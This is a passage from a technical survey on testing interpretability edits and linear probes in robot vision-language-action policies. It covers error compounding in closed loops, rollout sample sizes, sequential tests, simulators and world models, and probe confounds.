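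With this procedure, the steered result could not have been lower than the unsteered one, because every initial success counted toward both. The 74.4% is the success rate of a policy with a human supervisor and a second chance, not of a policy that reasons from the beginning. Some of the failed runs might also have recovered if the operator had switched on a random vector or let the robot continue, but the trials did not test either. The trials show that a vector computed in simulation can make a real robot write out its reasoning, and that many runs recovered afterwards. Testing whether the words themselves caused the recovery would require changing what the robot wrote and seeing whether it took a different route.

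## Testing an intervention by running the robot

Makowski and colleagues could test their vector on recorded situations because the navigation model's first output token showed whether the vector had made it reason. Most changes inside a robot policy can't be checked from one token like this. One forward pass often shows whether a patch changed a language model's answer, but in a policy reaching for scissors, it may show only that the gripper will move 2 mm farther left. The policy then computes its next movement from an image of the gripper in that new position, and so on. Researchers can tell whether the 2 mm mattered only at the end of the attempt.

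A running robot operates in a closed loop, where every action changes the next observation. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues point out that a changed action alone doesn't show whether the effect is meaningful or just noise, since a robot produces a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps.

### How a small error dies out or grows

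Suppose a researcher runs an edited and an unedited policy from the same start, and x is the distance between the two grippers. At each step the edit adds an error e, and the loop multiplies the existing distance by g:

x(t + 1) = g·x(t) + e.

With g = 0.9, the policy corrects a tenth of the distance at every step, and an error of 1 mm per step never adds up to more than 10 mm. With g = 1, nothing corrects the error, and the grippers are 100 mm apart after 100 steps. With g = 1.05, the existing deviation grows by 5% at each step, and after 100 steps the formula gives 2.6 metres, more than most arms can reach. The edit is the same in all three cases, and g cannot be determined from a single forward pass.

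Real manipulation is less regular than this. An offset of 5 mm may make no difference until the fingers close and miss the handle. The loop can also keep a policy stuck. When inaccurate SAE reconstructions pushed OpenVLA's actions toward zero, the robot stopped, so the image stayed the same and the policy kept producing actions near zero.

Researchers first worked out how bad this can get for imitation learning, which trains a policy on demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

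J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²·ε.

J is the total cost of an attempt with T steps, π* is the expert and π is the learner. ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in states the expert visits. The theorem assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that any action that differs from the expert's is wrong. The T² arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε on average, and a mistake can lead it to a state it has never seen, after which every remaining step may cost 1.

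The bound holds even if the expert is unskilled, so we can apply it to an edit by treating the unedited policy as the expert and the edited policy as the learner. If an attempt has 200 steps and the edit changes one action in a thousand, the two policies differ 0.2 times on average along the original path. The bound then limits the extra cost to 200² × 0.001 = 40, out of a maximum of 200. If the edit changes five actions in a thousand, the bound reaches 200 and no longer excludes any possible result.

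Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do show quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For 200 steps and ε = 0.001, this comes to 17.7 mistakes in place of 0.2.

The guarantee is better when mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u·T·ε. With u = 5, the same example gives a limit of 1. Here, though, ε is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, and the only way to find those states is to run it. Comparing actions on recorded frames from the unedited policy therefore gives only the quadratic guarantee.

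### When actions are continuous

Scoring each action as either an exact match or an error makes some sense for OpenVLA's 256 tokens, although it treats a neighbouring token as a complete mistake. It makes no sense for a policy that outputs real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets to within 1/n of the right value after n samples but almost never matches it exactly. Its error rate under this scoring is 1, so the bound becomes T², which is useless.

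They therefore measured errors by size and asked whether small errors stay small. Their definition of a stable system makes the multiplier g precise. Take two runs with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖, summed over k = 1, …, t.

The first term covers a difference in the starting state, and the second covers differences in the commands sent since then. The effect of each difference is multiplied by ρ at every step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, about a third of the effect of one wrong command remains after ten steps.

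If a learned policy and the robot together form such a stable system, the error in execution is at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's path, where L limits how strongly the policy's command reacts to a change in state. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, this factor is 30, however long the task lasts.

Their main theorem shows that a learner can't count on this. It assumes that the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, that the expert and the physics are smooth and deterministic, and that the learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know the physics. The learner's policy must also be simple: smooth, dependent only on the current state, and with any randomness unaffected by that state. There are then families of problems in which a simple policy can get its error on the expert's path down to the order of εₙ after n demonstrations, but in which every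 method that returns a simple policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an execution error of at least

c·min{1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(M·L²)}.

H is the number of steps, c is a constant, and M and L limit how sharply the policy can bend and react. The factor 1.05ᴴ grows from about 11 at 50 steps to 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200, but the error cannot exceed the cap on the right.

The proof uses two possible worlds, and the demonstrations don't show which one the learner is in. The expert for each world keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that copies the demonstrations with low error makes one of the two worlds unstable. It could avoid this by doing nothing, since both worlds are stable when left alone, but then it would copy them poorly.

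Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the problem. This particular construction doesn't apply to action chunks, because later commands in a chunk depend on an older state, not the current one. Nor does it apply to diffusion policies, because their randomness can vary with the state. Ordinary imitation also works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's path. But if the physics is unstable on its own, demonstrations alone can't prevent errors from growing exponentially, whatever the method.

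OpenVLA-OFT outputs chunks, and π0.5 combines chunks with flow matching, so neither meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem also describes a worst case, and grasping breaks its smoothness assumption because contact begins abruptly, so we can't use it to predict what a given edit will do to π0.5. Still, it shows that a stable robot, a well-behaved expert and a small action error are not enough to guarantee a small error in execution.

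Jin and colleagues silenced one SAE feature per task in layer 17 of the action expert in π0.5, a robot policy. They used 12 LIBERO tasks with 15 starting states each, and the unmodified policy had succeeded from all of these starts. The success rate fell to 83.9% when they silenced the feature for 10 steps shortly before the task would have been complete, to 71.1% for 30 steps, and to 16.7% for the whole rollout. Silencing it for the whole rollout reduced success to 0% on ten tasks and left it at 100% on the other two.

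This pattern is consistent with accumulating errors, but a longer edit is also a larger one, which could also explain the pattern. The effect of timing is just as hard to isolate. Silencing the feature for 30 steps earlier in the rollout gave 58.3%, worse than silencing it for the last 30 steps, but the researchers had placed the earlier window where the feature was most active.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

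Each rollout ends in success or failure, so a success rate p from n independent rollouts has a 95% margin of error of roughly

±1.96·√(p·(1 − p)/n).

At 90% success, 50 rollouts leave a margin of about 8 points either way. To compare an edited policy with an unedited one, a researcher needs enough rollouts to detect the smallest difference of interest. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number per condition is

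n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

For 90% against 85%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 rollouts with the edit and another 680 without. Larger effects need far fewer:

| Success rate with the edit (90% without) | Rollouts per condition |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |
| 50% | about 17 |

Detecting an edit that makes the policy slightly clumsier therefore takes more rollouts than detecting one that wrecks it. So studies are more likely to find large effects than small ones, especially when they test many edits with few rollouts each.

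Screening every feature takes an impractical number of rollouts. Each dictionary that Jin and colleagues trained for π0.5's action expert in simulation has 1,024 features. Testing each feature on the 40 LIBERO tasks, with 10 rollouts per task, takes 1,024 × 40 × 10 = 409,600 rollouts for one layer and one edit strength. The largest study so far, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), ran a little over 420,000 rollouts across six models and 12 types of experiment. It used about 10,000 A100 GPU-hours, including SAE training, or about 1.4 minutes per rollout.

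Testing 1,024 features with 400 rollouts each takes 409,600 rollouts, and 400 per feature is still too few to detect a 5-point drop reliably. If none of the features had an effect, about 51 would still appear to have one by chance at the 5% significance level. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,024 corrects for this, but the test then needs about 2,100 rollouts per feature, or more than two million in all.

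Jin and colleagues avoided the full screen by first ranking features using recorded rollouts, then testing only the top three to five from each ranking, with 5 rollouts per task. In a suite of ten tasks, each tested feature got 50 rollouts, enough to detect a collapse but not a drop of 5 points. Grant and colleagues used 20 to 50 rollouts per task for their main results and 5 for their earliest sweeps.

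These formulas assume independent rollouts, but even a large total may include many that are not independent. For some conditions, Grant and colleagues report 500 rollouts of π0.5, but the software gave each task a single fixed starting layout, so the 500 cover only ten layouts. The results are informative about those ten scenes and less so about scenes where the bowl is somewhere else. When π0.5 received no instruction on the Object suite, it succeeded in 31.6% of these 500 rollouts and in 22.0% of an earlier batch of 50. That 9.6-point gap is within the smaller batch's margin of error, which is about 11 points.

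### Comparing actions on recorded frames

The easiest substitute is to feed recorded images to both versions of a policy and measure how much their actions differ, which doesn't require running a robot or simulator.

Comparing an edited policy's commands with those in a recorded rollout works well for ruling edits out. If an edit changes none of the commands along the complete rollout, with the same sampling noise, then in a deterministic simulator the edited policy would have produced exactly that rollout. A researcher can discard the edit for that starting state without running the simulator.

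Once the commands do differ, the size of the difference poorly predicts success. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues compared several learned policies with one that always outputs zero. The zero policy imitated the expert badly and made larger errors at first, but its errors didn't accumulate, and over time it stayed closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies. Ranking the policies by action error on the expert's path would have put it last.

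Some edits also change the motion a lot without the robot failing the task. Jin and colleagues silenced features in OpenVLA that their ranking had linked to events such as a grasp. In pairs of rollouts that succeeded both with and without the edit, the gripper's path still deviated by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for randomly chosen features. A threshold on action error would have flagged many of these harmless changes. Before using action error in place of rollouts, researchers would have to check it against success rates for a range of edits on the same model and tasks.

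### Pairing the runs

Pairing makes each rollout more informative, though each still takes as much work to run. The researcher runs both versions of the policy from the same starting states and counts only the pairs that end differently. Suppose success falls from 90% to 85%. If the outcomes in each pair are unrelated, 22% of pairs will differ, and the comparison needs nearly 700 pairs. If the edit only turns successes into failures, 5% will differ, and about 155 pairs are enough. Real edits will mostly fall in between, because a slightly different grasp can break or rescue an attempt more or less at random.

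Testing an edit only from starts where the unmodified policy succeeded, as Jin and colleagues did in their timing experiment, biases the result. Such a test can't show an improvement. The policy will also have succeeded from some of those starts by luck, and may fail from them the next time even without an edit. In that experiment, the policy succeeded in 91.7% of runs with a random feature silenced, and one LIBERO-Long task, with a success rate of 26.7%, accounted for most of the failures. Silencing the feature may have damaged performance on that task, or the policy may already have been unreliable there. A second unmodified run from each start would show which.

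With flow-matching policies, researchers have to match the sampling noise as well. In most experiments this only reduces random variation, but Grant and colleagues found a case in which it changes the result. They copied activations from one run of π0.5 into another at the last two layers of the action expert. This fixes the expert's output v at every flow-matching step. The final action is the starting noise plus all the updates, so the recorded run gives

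a_source = ε_source + δ·Σv.

A new run with the same v but fresh noise gives

a_new = ε_new + δ·Σv = a_source + (ε_new − ε_source).

Normally the expert removes the fresh noise that a run starts from. Overwriting its output with the updates from a recorded run prevents this, so the difference between the two runs' starting noise carries through to the motor commands. Suppose that, for one motor, the recorded run started at 0.8 and ended at −0.2, so its updates added up to −1.0. With the same updates, a new run that starts 0.5 lower, at 0.3, also ends 0.5 lower, at −0.7.

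Reusing the recorded noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. Two draws of fresh noise gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action size of 1.03. The researchers noticed the problem only on a physical arm, so their simulated experiments contain this error.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes rollouts when the answer is obvious early. In a sequential test, the researcher updates the evidence after every rollout and stops when it crosses one of two limits set in advance. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. To test whether an edit has lowered success from a known 90% to 85%, the researcher starts a score at zero and adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 for every failure and ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057 for every success. The researcher stops and concludes that success has dropped if the score exceeds 2.77, or that it hasn't dropped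 if the score falls below −1.56. These limits allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real drop.

A fixed one-sided test with the same error rates would need about 250 rollouts of the edited policy. The sequential test needs about 120 on average if the edit is harmless and about 155 if it lowers the success rate by 5 points. If the robot fails every time, the test ends after seven rollouts. The sequential test therefore saves the most in the kind of screening that needs the most rollouts, where editing a few features makes the policy fail and editing most of them has no effect.

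The figures assume that the researcher knows the 90% exactly. Measuring it also takes many rollouts, though the same set can be reused for every feature. The researcher also has to set the limits before the rollouts begin. Checking an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stopping once it reaches the 5% level produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

### Simulators and learned world models

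Nearly all the evidence on edits inside VLAs comes from simulators, so it depends on how well a simulator predicts how a physical robot will behave. The standard check is to run several policies both in the simulator and on the physical robot, then compare their success rates. Grant and colleagues included SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates a Google robot and a WidowX arm and was built to study how well simulated results transfer to physical robots.

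A simulator can pass this check for ordinary policies and still mislead researchers about an edit, particularly if they choose a lenient measure. When Grant and colleagues tested copying in simulation, for example, they judged whether the edited policy's actions pointed in the same direction as the recorded ones. By this measure, the copying worked in all 54 episodes of one experiment, despite the noise error. The physical arm had to execute the actual values, and there the same error weakened the effect and put the gripper commands out of scale.

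A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted image and the world model predicts the next one, so the policy can run in a loop without a robot or a hand-built simulator. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, PhysCanvas, which also predicts touch-sensor readings and whether the task is complete. The four physical tasks were placing a test tube, unscrewing a bottle cap, moving a block and handling a Rubik's Cube. For each task, they compared success rates in the world model with real success rates over nine batches of trials from three kinds of policy.

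The average correlation between predicted and real success rates rose from 0.602 to 0.885 after further training of the world model, in which a separate network judged whether the predicted images showed the right outcome. Images can look convincing but show the wrong outcome, such as an object held firmly after it should have slipped. Training π0.5 inside the improved world model also raised its average success on the real tasks from 59.1% to 70.8%, so the predictions must have captured something real about the tasks.

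This is promising for testing edits but not yet enough. Nine batches per task is a small sample, and a correlation of 0.885 from nine points is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.54 to 0.98. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted success rates match the actual ones. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the world model predicts 70%, 75% and 80%, the correlation is perfect even though each 20-point difference has shrunk to 5 points.

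The batches also came from ordinary policies, which can differ a great deal from each other. An edit may shift success by only a few points, or make the arm move in ways that no recorded trajectory contains. A world model trained on recordings has little basis for predicting the results of such movements. Xing and colleagues' comparison would have to include edited policies before a researcher could rely on it to test edits.

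### What the success rate leaves out

Two policies can complete the same tasks but behave quite differently while doing them. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven policies, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, which learns to predict future scenes during training but does not predict them when it acts. Their success rates on LIBERO were almost the same, 96.6% for π0.5 and 97.1% for VLA-JEPA, but π0.5 moved objects it did not need to touch about seven times as far as VLA-JEPA did.

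One group of these measures describes the commands. Mai and colleagues calculate how much each command differs from the one before, a(t) − a(t−1), and how abruptly that difference changes. They also measure the jump between the end of one action chunk and the start of the next. A robot that barely moves also scores as smooth, so they separately count failed attempts in which the commands hardly change. π0 failed in about a third of its attempts, and such failures made up 9.3% of all attempts.

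Measures based on a policy's commands also depend on whether the policy outputs positions or changes in position, so it is safer to compare models by the path of the gripper.

Other measures track how the objects move. If d(t) is the distance between the target object and its goal at time t, and the attempt ends at time T, progress is d(0) − d(T). A step counts as backward when d grows by more than a small tolerance. π0.5 made 53.2 backward steps per attempt, and VLA-JEPA made 22.3. The movement of the other objects measures how much the robot disturbs the scene.

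Researchers can also measure stages, recording whether the robot grasped, lifted, transported and placed the object. An attempt fails whether an edit prevents the grasp or makes the robot drop the object at the last moment, but the two failures suggest different explanations. The stage measures of Mai and colleagues seem rough, though. They record a completed placement in only 42.1% of π0.5's attempts, less than half its success rate. Some LIBERO tasks, such as turning on a stove, involve no placing, which may account for part of the gap.

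Contact is the hardest to observe. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, an object can slip, or the robot can switch to a different object, without any visible change in the gripper's path. Detecting these events requires data on contact, force or the objects' motion. A simulator can supply this data, but a physical robot needs extra sensors or cameras.

Measuring a distance instead of recording only success or failure can also reduce the number of rollouts needed, because each rollout provides more information. In 250 pairs of rollouts per group, silencing OpenVLA's event-linked features moved the gripper's path 5.37 cm farther from the unmodified path than silencing random features did (95% interval 4.69 to 6.09 cm). With 250 unpaired rollouts per condition, the researchers would probably have missed a drop in success from 90% to 85%.

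But deviation from a path shows only that something changed, and a random disturbance also pushes the arm off its path. This is why the comparison with random features matters. A better measure is the specific effect the edit should have. For a feature that supposedly controls height, this is how high the robot lifts the object, and Jin and colleagues found edits that raised a bowl higher while the robot still completed the task. Researchers also need to pick one measure beforehand, because with a dozen available, some edit will seem to affect at least one of them by chance.

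### Testing on a physical robot

In Jin and colleagues' trials with coloured chips, a Mobile ALOHA arm took 5 seconds to move to its first position, and each attempt then lasted up to 10 seconds (300 steps at 30 steps a second). At that pace, comparing a 90% success rate with an 85% one would take nearly six hours of movement, for 1,360 attempts across the two conditions. If resetting the table took a minute each time, the total would be about 28 hours. Screening 1,024 features with 409,600 attempts would take 71 days of movement, not counting resets.

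Studies on physical robots are therefore small. Grant and colleagues tested their copied activations on a UR10e arm with one model, one pair of tasks and 23 to 26 attempts per condition, which was enough to detect the effect because it was large. In one direction, the arm carried out the copied task in 18 of 26 attempts (95% interval 50.0% to 83.5%), while the unmodified policy never did so in 25. A sample this small could not have shown whether an edit made the arm slightly less reliable. On this robot, the unmodified policy succeeded in 76.2% of 210 attempts at seven tasks, which leaves less room to detect damage than π0.5's scores above 90% on LIBERO.

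Pairing runs is also harder on a physical robot, because a person has to put every object back, while a simulator restores the scene exactly. Under the copied activations, moving an object by about a centimetre was enough to make the UR10e's grasp fail, so a failure caused by a careless reset could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The software can still repeat the sampling noise exactly on a physical robot.

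Safety also limits which edits researchers can try. In simulation, Jin and colleagues scaled features in π0.5's action expert from full strength down to zero and found that success collapsed within a narrow range of strengths. A setting slightly beyond that range can make a physical arm swing widely and endanger the robot and people nearby, so the researchers restricted the strengths in all their hardware trials. If an edit has little effect on a physical arm, the feature may be unimportant, or the researchers may have had to keep the edit too weak to show the feature's effect.

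## What linear probes recover and whether the policy uses it

Researchers can train a linear probe with only recorded activations and a known quantity to predict from them, without changing the policy or running new rollouts. A probe also doesn't depend on a vocabulary or a target token, so it works on OpenVLA and on both networks in π0.5 much as it does on a language model.

Probe labels are often easier to get for robot policies than for language models. Probing a language model for sentiment requires someone to judge the sentiment of every sentence, but a simulator provides the exact position of every object, the state of the gripper and every command. On a physical robot, researchers have to work the labels out from sensors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's kinematics, joint sensors in the hand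 and object outlines in the camera images, and reports finding no wrong labels in 30 demonstrations.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose z is the height of the gripper. For every recorded timestep i there is an activation vector hᵢ and a height zᵢ, and fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise

Σ (w·hᵢ + b − zᵢ)².

An OpenVLA activation has 4,096 numbers, enough freedom to fit a few thousand timesteps perfectly by accident. Researchers therefore often add a penalty on large weights, and they score the probe on data it wasn't fitted to. The usual score is

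R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where ẑ is the prediction and z̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. If the height varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.81 still leaves a typical error of 4.4 cm, too much for most grasps, and 0.99 leaves 1 cm.

For yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl, researchers report accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so random guessing gives 0.5.

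Buurmeijer and colleagues call their probe an observer, after the control-theory term for an estimator of something one cannot measure directly. A layer holds one vector for each of its N positions. They average these into a single vector x and predict the quantity ξ from it:

x = (1/N)·Σ hᵢ, summed over the positions, and ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b.

Averaging loses information about where something is in the image, although this harms these probes much less than it harms some sparse autoencoders. For policies that output chunks of commands, the probe's label is also an average over the chunk, so the probe cannot show whether the arm will move at the beginning of the chunk or at the end.

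### States are easier to decode than actions

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained observers on π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 with data from LIBERO and DROID, and on OpenVLA with BridgeData V2, another collection of real robot recordings. They probed only the backbones and reported the best layer for each quantity.

The probes predicted the position of the robot's hand with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00 across all models and datasets, and its orientation with an R² between 0.53 and 0.99. They scored well below this on the corresponding movement commands. The probes detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open, but their accuracy on the gripper command varied more. π0.5 had the highest average R² for continuous quantities on both LIBERO and DROID. OpenVLA's scores come from a different dataset, so they don't show whether its activations are easier or harder to decode than those of the other models.

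The dataset affected probe scores more than the way a model outputs actions did. Action scores were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, while state scores were nearly the same. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on LIBERO learn a fairly rigid mapping from states to actions, whereas the human operators in DROID moved in more varied ways.

The labels may explain much of the difference between the probe results for states and actions. The hand is visible in the image, and the input to π0.5 includes the joint readings as text. The policy still has to compute its action, and in π0.5 the action expert does much of that computation after the backbone has finished. The action labels also record what the demonstrator did. If demonstrators took different routes from the same image, the best prediction is the average of their actions, and R² can be low even if the backbone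 represents every route.

Two earlier studies probed OpenVLA alone. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded five successful rollouts for each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. At every layer, they trained one probe for facts about objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and one for the state of the action, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl or should move toward the plate. Both kinds of probe were more than 90% accurate at most layers. They did not find the order they had expected, with object facts in early layers and action states in later ones.

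These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often each fact is true. Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, but for a fact that is true in 3% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no" is still right 97% of the time. They split the data by whole episodes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so with a random split of frames, a probe could score well by memorising the frame before.

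Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether the model represents what will happen next. They averaged OpenVLA's image embeddings at time t into a vector e(t) and trained probes to predict the change

e(t + K) − e(t)

from the activations at time t, for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the next state, which looks almost the same as the current one. Of 128 combinations of layer, probe type, K and LIBERO suite, 123 had a positive R², and none of these probes worked after the researchers shuffled the labels. Probes on activations also beat probes on the embeddings themselves, so the layers of the model add something that makes the change easier to predict.

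Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations encode the robot's upcoming movement, which largely determines how the next images will differ. Their scores rose with K, which would also happen if the probes detected the stage of the task. For example, when the robot is halfway through carrying a bowl, the next 30 steps look similar in most rollouts.

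### Separating quantities that change together

Time, stage, position and next action are closely linked in a robot task. Shortly before a robot grasps a bowl, its hand is low and near the bowl, about the same number of steps have usually passed, and the gripper is about to close. A probe trained to predict whether the gripper will close next can therefore score well by using the hand's height or the elapsed time.

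Grant and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA-OFT to predict how many steps an episode would take. On the Goal suite, R² was already 0.845 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.941 at layer 24. The model has computed almost nothing by layer 0, so the probe is unlikely to be reading a prediction of when the episode will end. It is probably picking up which task the instruction specifies, which helps predict episode length because tasks differ in their typical length. By layer 8, another probe could identify the task with 97.7% to 100% accuracy.

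In a flow-matching policy, the action expert receives an almost finished action as input at the last step. Ahmed and colleagues found that 57% to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at this step was copied from that action, so a probe there mostly recovers the expert's input. When they instead probed the backbone of π0.5 at the last token of the instruction, before the expert runs, they could still predict the next action with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00.

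Probing an untrained copy of a model shows how much of a probe's score comes from the input. Ahmed and colleagues probed π0.5 on a physical robot task in which it puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Their probes reached a median AUROC of 0.998 on the trained backbone. They still reached 0.87 on a backbone with random weights, because even an untrained network carries information from the image and the joint readings. In the action expert, random weights reduced the score from at least 0.997 to 0.51, so the score there depended on training.

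None of this separates height from the decision to close the gripper. To do that, a researcher can first predict the decision from time and position alone, then add the activations and measure the gain:

gain = R²(time, position, activations) − R²(time, position).

If time and position alone give 0.85 and adding the activations gives 0.90, the activations add only 0.05, however well they do on their own. Researchers can also change the scene to break the link between hand height and gripper closing, for example by putting the bowl on a box so that the hand is no longer low when the gripper closes.

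### When a probe's direction has the opposite effect

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. To test whether the policy uses it, Grant and colleagues trained probes that predicted the robot's actions with an R² of 97% to 98%. When they removed the probes' directions from the activations, the rollouts failed. This suggests that the policy uses those directions, but a control is needed because removing unrelated directions with as much variance might also have made the rollouts fail.

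A probe's weights don't necessarily show how changing an activation would affect the policy's action. Suppose a policy computes its action as a = 2p − q, and q almost always equals p. Then a is about equal to q in the recordings, so a linear probe that predicts a from q alone will have a positive weight on q. But raising q by 1 while holding p fixed lowers a by 1.

At layer 11 of π0.5's action expert, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, the direction in which a change to the activations increases a movement most. They compared it with four supervised probes, for moving along +x in two suites, moving down and closing the gripper. All four pointed partly opposite to the gradient, as did the directions they had found with a sparse autoencoder, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The probes had correctly identified a quantity that affects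 the movement but had the wrong sign for changing it.

In OpenVLA, directions fitted to the labels moved the arm as labelled. In the backbones of π0 and π0-FAST, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that pushing activations along an observer's direction changed the commands gradually, and they used this effect to build a controller. Researchers therefore have to measure how a probe's direction affects motion separately for each model and each part of it.

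### Leaving out or changing the instruction

The instruction is a good test case because researchers can change it without changing the scene. Grant and colleagues gave policies the correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one and several other variants. They report that probes on the late layers of every language-capable model identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, including 99.3% for the backbone of π0.5.

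This classification is fairly easy because an empty prompt has fewer tokens than a full one and a negated prompt contains "don't". A probe could therefore succeed without the model having understood either prompt. The result shows that information about the wording is still present late in the network.

Whether the robot needed the instruction depended on the suite and the model. The table gives success rates in percent, first with the correct prompt and then with an empty one. A dash means the study doesn't report both figures. X-VLA's correct-prompt figure for Long comes from a separate batch.

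| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | – | 97.0 → 0.0 | 83.0 → 67.0 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the image cannot show which one the robot should do. Every model tested there failed most of the time without an instruction. In the Object suite, the objects on the table can reveal the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded there 96% of the time without an instruction, though in only 50 rollouts.

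The Object results don't fully support Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the models use the prompt only when they cannot determine the goal from the scene. On Object, π0.5 lost 59 points and SmolVLA failed in all 500 rollouts. In a smaller test, SmolVLA failed in all 12 rollouts with empty, one-token or irrelevant prompts but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the real instruction. On the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different SmolVLA checkpoint fell only from 85% to 82%. How a model was fine-tuned seems to affect its use of the prompt as much as whether the scene shows the goal does.

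An empty prompt is also an unusual input, so it may disturb a policy for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Prompts that name the wrong object avoid this problem. With such prompts, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of rollouts on Object and 47% on Long, but never on Goal.

In an early workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported that empty prompts caused no significant loss of success (p > 0.24) and drew the much more sweeping conclusion that the models read language but don't use it. Failing to detect an effect didn't show that there was none. The abstract drew on about 25,000 rollouts and three models, one of which takes no instructions. The latest version, which is much larger, replaces that conclusion with the graded pattern in the table.

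When the prompt said not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 rollouts (96.7%), compared with 26 of 30 (86.7%) without the negation. The difference may well be chance. The negation clearly didn't stop the policy, but a robot trained only on demonstrations of tasks being carried out gets little training signal about what "don't" means. The negated prompt also still names the object and the goal, which may have been enough for π0.5 to identify the task.

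Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name in the instruction, kept the scene the same, and compared where π0.5's hand ended up. The name explained 5.7% of the variation in final position on Object and 1.6% on Goal, and neither result was statistically significant. On Spatial it explained 16.9% (p = 0.067), but with only 60 rollouts the test could have missed a real effect. π0.5 apparently needs a task-like instruction to start acting, but often doesn't use the object's name to determine where to reach.

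The probe's accuracy would not have predicted how much performance drops without the prompt, since the probe can identify the prompt whether the drop is 4 points or 97. Patching can test inside the network whether the policy uses the prompt. In four of five models, an edit at the instruction's positions restored the chosen task when no instruction was given.

### Predicting failure

A probe can serve as a failure alarm if the activation pattern it detects reliably comes before failures such as a dropped bowl, even if the policy doesn't use the information the probe finds. The confounds still matter, because an alarm that has only learned which tasks are difficult won't help much during an attempt.

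Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. At each timestep, a logistic regression used layer 0 activations, averaged over the image positions and the last 40 steps, to predict whether the run would succeed. On 95 held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.80 with the raw activations and 0.81 with features from a sparse autoencoder.

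Successful episodes end early, so nearly all the episodes still running at late timesteps are failures. Rogers and colleagues therefore compared the probes' accuracy with that of a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at that timestep. The probes beat this baseline in the early and middle parts of the episodes. In the first 80 steps, their AUROC was 0.68.

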